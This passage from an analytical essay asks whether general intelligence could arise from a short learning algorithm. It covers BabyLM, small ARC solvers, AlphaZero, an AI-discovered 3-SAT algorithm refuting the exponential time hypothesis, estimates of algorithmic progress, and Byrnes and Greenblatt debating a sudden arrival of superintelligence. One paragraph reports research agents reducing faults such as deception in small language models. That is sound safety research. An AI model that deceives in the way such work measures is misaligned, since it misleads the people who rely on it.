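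Nobody would call these compressors generally intelligent, so the measure must leave out much of general intelligence. A compressor never has to choose an action or work on an unfamiliar task, and the rules let entrants tune their programs to this one file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that some recent entries depend heavily on such tuning, and doubts that a better score means a more intelligent system.

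### Learning from a child's share of words

Entrants in the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers then test the model's grammar, its understanding of sentences and some of its knowledge of the world. In a typical grammar question, the model has to give a higher probability to "the cats are asleep" than to "the cats is asleep".

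The winner of the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, answered about 86 per cent of the main grammar questions correctly after training on 100 million words. On a test of basic knowledge about physical and social situations, it scored less than 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Many teams tried presenting simple text before difficult text, as parents might, but this rarely helped much. Entries that used more computing power tended to do better.

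About as many words as a child encounters seem to be enough for even a fairly ordinary network to learn most of English grammar, but they have not been enough for common sense. The low score on world knowledge is hard to interpret because the models were trained without sight, touch or conversation. Frank worries that even the best learner might fail on this kind of data. Researchers can generate better material with a large language model, as they did for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, but a network trained on such stories benefits indirectly from the large model's training data.

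### Networks that have seen only puzzles

Chollet's ARC puzzles make it possible to test a system without using any human language. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, has no training set. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network of 76,000 weights and searches for the shortest description of that puzzle, including the missing answer. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC, at about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU.

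Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from the same year, has 7 million weights. It repeatedly uses a two-layer network to improve its draft answer. After training on ARC-style puzzles and many altered copies of them, it solved 45 per cent of the first set and 8 per cent of the harder second set. Another small network from 2025, which treats the puzzles as images, reached 60 per cent on the first set.

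Large models do much better. By February 2026, the best had passed 90 per cent on the first set and 80 per cent on the second, and stronger models have followed. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, but they are also thousands of times larger and use far more computing per puzzle, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much the training text contributes.

The small models show that a network can infer some unfamiliar rules without any human text, but they relied on assumptions built into their design. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours makes no difference, and gave it operations suited to moving shapes around. These assumptions are sensible for ARC and take little code, but they wouldn't help a model learn to cook. If each new kind of task needed its own small model with its own assumptions, Minsky would be right that intelligence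 depends on many specialised mechanisms.

### Nothing but the rules

AlphaZero, from 2017, is the clearest case of ability that did not come from human data. Its designers gave it only the rules of chess, a network suited to board games, and a method for searching ahead. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it then won 28 and drew the rest.

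AlphaZero's ability came from computation. The rules of the game and the program are short, and a short generator can supply the random numbers, so the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights is tiny. By this measure, which is also used for language models, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues consider this conclusion absurd, since the weights contain openings, tactics and strategy that nobody had put there. They attribute the problem to Kolmogorov complexity ignoring computing time. For anyone with limited computing power, having the program is very different from having the result of running it.

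AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, refutes the general claim that a short program can only be as good as its data. But chess and Go suit such a program unusually well, because they allow unlimited practice against an opponent of exactly the right strength. AlphaZero needed about 44 million games of chess, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years.

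Later systems don't need to be given the rules, and they need less real practice. The LessWrong post describes EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of how a game responds to its actions, then practises on that model. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human scores on 15 of 26 Atari games. But in *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000. Byrnes objects to calling such systems as efficient as people, because they replace real games with an enormous number of imagined ones. His objection matters for comparing them with the brain, but it hardly affects thesis 2 as long as there is enough compute to run the imagined games.

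### A core without the facts

Language models might also contain a small general reasoner alongside many memorised facts. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes Karpathy's proposal to separate the two by building a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would look up facts as needed.

Despite its name, this is not a core algorithm in the compact view's sense, because its three billion weights are all learned content and take up 6 GB, 120,000 times as much as a compressed 5,000-line program. If the model worked, it would show that a general reasoner needs much less knowledge than today's models have, but not that a learner could acquire the reasoning without first reading about all those facts.

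The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that a model's ability to reason can be separated from what it learns from data. A model learns a technique from many examples of its use, and may lose the technique if engineers remove those examples. Larger models also seem to form broader concepts, such as "animal" as well as "dog", and good reasoning may depend on such concepts.

In 2025, researchers at the company Goodfire tried something close to this separation by removing the parts of a language model's weights that seemed to be used for memorisation. The model lost almost all its ability to recite training text word for word, but kept most of its skill at logic problems. Its arithmetic dropped by about a third, perhaps because it had partly memorised its sums. The result suggests that some reasoning can survive without the memorised text, while other skills depend on it. Nobody has yet built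 a model that reasons as well as the leading ones with almost none of their factual knowledge.

### A fair test without human text

A learner that became generally intelligent without any human text would completely answer the objection. But expecting it to invent algebra would be asking too much, because a person who grew up without language or teachers wouldn't do so either. As Hanson stressed, people depend on inherited culture.

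In a fairer test, the learner would first explore a physical or simulated world without text or demonstrations. It should then handle unfamiliar tools, games and robot bodies about as quickly as a person can, without new code for each. In a second stage, teachers could talk to it, using no more than the 100 million words a child hears. If it could then learn a new subject from an ordinary textbook, its general ability could hardly have come from the trillions of words that language models are trained on.

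A harder version would test a group of learners. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who first came together in large numbers at schools in the late 1970s, developed a new sign language that no adult had taught them. If artificial learners created a language as rich and passed it on to newcomers, that would show they can produce some of what human text now supplies.

Early signs suggest that training data needn't come from people to be useful. In a 2026 experiment described in the LessWrong post, Lee and colleagues trained a network on grids of cells that change according to random rules before giving it any text. After 160 million tokens of this data, the network learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a network prepared with ten times as many tokens of web text. The gain is modest, and the network still needed the text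 afterwards.

For either version of the test to mean much, the designers would have to finalize the program before anyone chose the tasks, and keep the simulated world general. If they know that the test involves locked doors and fill the world with doors and keys, they have supplied part of the answer, and the code for those doors and keys belongs in the line count.

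## Why a short algorithm could still be hard to find

Nobody has written a program of any length that would pass such a test. Thesis 4 is that people or AI systems can find a short one soon, and the common objection is that somebody should have found it already. A much more powerful learning method would be worth a fortune, and companies have spent many billions of dollars looking for better ones.

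### How much a failed search proves

The strength of the objection depends on how likely researchers were to have found the program by now if it existed. If someone initially gives the program a 50 per cent probability of existing, the failure to find it lowers that probability to 44 per cent if researchers had an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and to 17 per cent if they had a 20 per cent chance.

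Computer scientists reason in the same way about fast algorithms. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a roughly two-year-old draft on why people doubt that certain problems have fast solutions. On the many failed attempts to find them, it says, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." The draft gives more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for one of these problems, SAT, would also solve a huge family of others. A similar point strengthens the objection to thesis 4. A general learner would be useful for vision, speech, translation and planning, so researchers in all those fields had a chance to find it.

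Byrnes answers the objection in *Foom & Doom 1*. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive suddenly, years after they first became possible, but lists wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the torpedo-shaped baseball bat of 2025 and nuclear chain reactions as arguable exceptions. Most of these are weak comparisons. Hardly anybody was looking for a better suitcase, for example. Physicists did look for chain reactions, but they had a reactor running only four years after fission was discovered in late 1938. His example of causal inference is closer, because researchers were confused for decades about when data can show that one thing causes another, until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

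Byrnes considers the human cortex his strongest argument. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do, and the simulations that support some of them have no practical use. If one of the theories were correct and complete, programmers could use it to build a system that sees, speaks and does science. So at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered after decades of well-funded work.

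The cortex shows that an algorithm for general intelligence can stay undiscovered, but it does not show that the algorithm is short. Researchers may also have found its essentials without recognising them, since a trained network and a piece of cortex could learn in much the same way despite being made of different parts. Several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well but not much better. All these architectures may be close to the best that any learner can do, or they may share a weakness that the cortex lacks.

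Byrnes's estimate of the computing power AGI needs makes the objection harder for him to answer. People who think AGI needs a large data centre can reply that hardly anyone could afford to try until recently. Byrnes expects one gaming GPU to be enough, and thousands of researchers have had one for years. If he is right about the hardware, the missing idea must be very hard to think of.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

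In October 2026, AI systems found an algorithm that most experts had thought impossible. It solves 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the goal is to determine whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has up to three variables, such as "a or b or not c". Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts.

Researchers had been reducing this number for decades. The table leaves out factors that grow much more slowly.

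| Best known method | Steps for n variables | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trying everything | 2^n | 10^30 |
| 1985 | 1.6181^n | 8 × 10^20 |
| 1999 | 1.3334^n | 3 × 10^12 |
| August 2026 | 1.3070^n | 4 × 10^11 |

The last figure comes from *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. Between 1999 and August 2026, the number of steps for 100 variables fell only about sevenfold. Every method in the table is exponential, so each extra variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. If it is true, exponential growth is unavoidable, because for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

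OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm needs about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a similar result. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels' worth of text.

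Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that gave up some speed for clarity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas but used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

Messy first versions are common in this field. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a famous result about checking proofs. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof. The first generally intelligent program could likewise be long and untidy even if a short one exists.

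### What one such case can show

The 3-SAT result shows that experts can miss an important algorithm for decades even when it has a fairly short explanation. Nothing in the earlier record of small improvements indicated that it was coming. This weakens the argument that a slow, steady trend in AI rules out a sudden discovery.

But the new algorithm has no practical use so far, whereas thesis 4 is about a program that people can run. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new formula would beat 1.307^n only for puzzles with more than about 2^560 variables, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every choice unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards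 Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will beat the method that practical solvers already use.

Nobody could have found the new algorithm by experiment, because on any puzzle that fits in a computer it performs no better than exhaustive search. In AI, researchers could recognize a powerful learning method by running it. They have therefore had more ways to find one, and their failure is stronger evidence that no short algorithm exists.

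The case was also selected from the successes. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received, though its release of 6 October covered 372 major open problems. Anyone who picks a famous success from such a list will conclude that decades of failure meant little.

A search for an algorithm can also fail because the algorithm doesn't exist, as happened with matrix multiplication. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes fewer than n³ steps, and many experts came to believe that the exponent could fall to 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident of 2. Nobody has a comparable proof about general intelligence, so it is hard to tell from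 an unsuccessful search whether a short algorithm is hard to find or doesn't exist.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

The history of language models gives more direct evidence about how learning algorithms improve. Researchers usually measure an improvement by how much less computing the new method needs to reach the same level of performance. If the old method needs 100 units of computing and the new one needs 20, the gain is fivefold.

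The answer can depend on the size of the models. Suppose the old method's error falls with computing C as a · C^(−α) and the new method's as b · C^(−β). When the new method uses C units, the old method needs more by a factor of

G = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1).

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If β is 20 per cent larger than α, the gain grows with C^0.2. A method that is twice as efficient in a small experiment would then improve as follows:

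| Operations used by the new method | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2-fold |
| 10^21 | 8-fold |
| 10^24 | 32-fold |

Someone who measured the gain each year as companies built larger models would see steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody had come up with a new idea since the first year.

Something like this seems to have happened. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main innovations of that period by removing them from small models one at a time. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimated from other studies that the rest added less than another tenfold. It then compared methods at several model sizes. Most innovations gave a similar gain at each size, but the advantage of transformers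 over long short-term memory networks grew with size. After extrapolating to larger models, the paper could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

This is good evidence that one large idea can outweigh dozens of small ones. But it relies on extending trends from small experiments to models far larger than any trained in those experiments. It also covers only training before 2024, so it leaves out most of what companies have since done with reinforcement learning.

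More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into a single scale and compares how much computing different models needed to reach the same point on it. It estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold a year for the earlier figure of 22,000-fold over 11 years. The newer estimate counts anything that raises scores without more computing as an algorithmic gain, including better training data.

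In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true if the benefits of many ideas are visible only in large experiments. In that case, a researcher with one GPU could test the right idea and wrongly discard it.

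These figures are weak evidence of the algorithm's length. A gain of 22,000-fold could come from 105 separate improvements of 10 per cent each, because 1.1^105 is about 22,000. At 20 lines each, they would take only 2,100 lines, but finding them all would probably take a large field many years. If a few ideas instead account for most of the gain, a small group could find them suddenly.

### How much work remains after the breakthrough

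Byrnes expects a sudden arrival. His argument has four steps:

1. The cortex has a short core algorithm that language models lack.
2. Once a program based on such a core does anything impressive, it will take only about 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.
3. Training it will take about a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022.
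4. A small group could therefore go from results that nobody notices to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run.

*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that an algorithm with a short core can still take a lot of work to find. He points out that language models took years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could convey their core. A short final description leaves out everything researchers tried and abandoned, and the work of finding settings that are reliable at scale.

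Greenblatt also expects someone to find part of the algorithm, or an inefficient form of it, before anyone has the complete version. Companies could run this weaker version on large clusters or combine it with language models, so it would become useful long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The new method would then speed up existing progress instead of appearing suddenly.

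Byrnes doesn't think the history of language models applies to the core algorithm he has in mind. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that it is somewhat misleading to describe their progress as a long series of improvements, and that any truth in that description comes from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing. Language models also become useful early because they imitate people. A learner that starts from nothing has to reach human understanding by itself, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes expects this to be most of the work, and thinks a system that can reach human level will need little more to surpass it.

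He then asks his critics what would make progress gradual. Something would have to improve slowly enough to keep the system short of superintelligence while still letting it do impressive work, and he can't think what that would be. If researchers get stuck, he says, they can consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which will become much easier to use once somebody understands the basic design.

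Greenblatt's argument about weaker versions is stronger than Byrnes's. AlphaZero had useful predecessors, including a version of AlphaGo that learned partly from human games. Companies also have good reason to spend more on computing if that lets them use a promising method sooner. Byrnes could still be right if the core works only when all its parts are present, since half of it would then be useless even on a large cluster. Yudkowsky's comparison with the heart describes parts that depend on each other in this way. But the more such parts there are, the harder it is to explain why finishing the algorithm would take so little work.

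Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because it leaves out work done before the new method is clearly relevant to AGI. For Byrnes, that means the method does worthwhile intellectual work that language models can't. As language models improve, this standard rises, and the figure leaves out more of the work. His figure could be right even if reaching that point took decades, in which case thesis 4 would be false.

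### Letting machines do the searching

Researchers can also write programs that look for learning algorithms. Google's *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the classic example, evolved programs from about 65 basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from errors.

1. Begin with a population of empty programs.
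2. Score each one on small classification tasks.
3. Copy a program that did well, and change the copy at random, for example by adding an instruction.
4. Remove the oldest program and repeat.

The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, then added known improvements such as averaging the weights over time. Its programs had at most a few dozen instructions. If each instruction takes 18 bits, 40 instructions take 720 bits, or nine lines at the compressed rate. A blind search could manage only 76 bits, so this one must have gained a great deal from building on partial successes. Even so, as few as one program in 10^12 was any good at some of the simplest tasks. The tasks were also tiny, and people already knew the methods it found.

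DeepMind researchers Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. They had many agents play games while sharing one learning rule, and repeatedly adjusted the rule so that the agents earned more reward. The new rule beat the best handwritten ones on 57 Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search.

The DiscoRL rule is a neural network, so its length is harder to judge. A network with 100,000 weights at 16 bits each would take as much space as 20,000 lines of code. But a much shorter program produced the weights, using games that already existed, so the rule counts as learned content. By this way of counting, people might never have to write the algorithm that makes a system intelligent, only a short program that finds it with a practical amount of computing.

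AI research agents search differently, because they can read papers, reason about why something failed and write new code. They can find algorithms that experts missed, as Claude did for 3-SAT. They have also made progress on learning methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

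AI models are less good at judging an idea before testing it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. This weakness would be a serious handicap if the missing idea looks unpromising for years, but it may not last. In 2022 Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He later admitted on the blog *Computational Complexity* that he had not imagined it would be finding the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still doubts that it will settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science, on its own.

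Testing a general learner takes much longer than checking a proof, which an agent can do within minutes using a proof checker, because the learner has to learn a great deal before its generality shows. Training with 3 × 10^23 operations, a rough estimate of what a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Testing a thousand candidates at that scale would cost $200 million, and testing a million, $200 billion. Agents would therefore have to rely on small experiments, which can miss a method whose advantage appears only at scale. If Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU is enough, each full test might cost a few hundred dollars, and a large company could afford a million of them.
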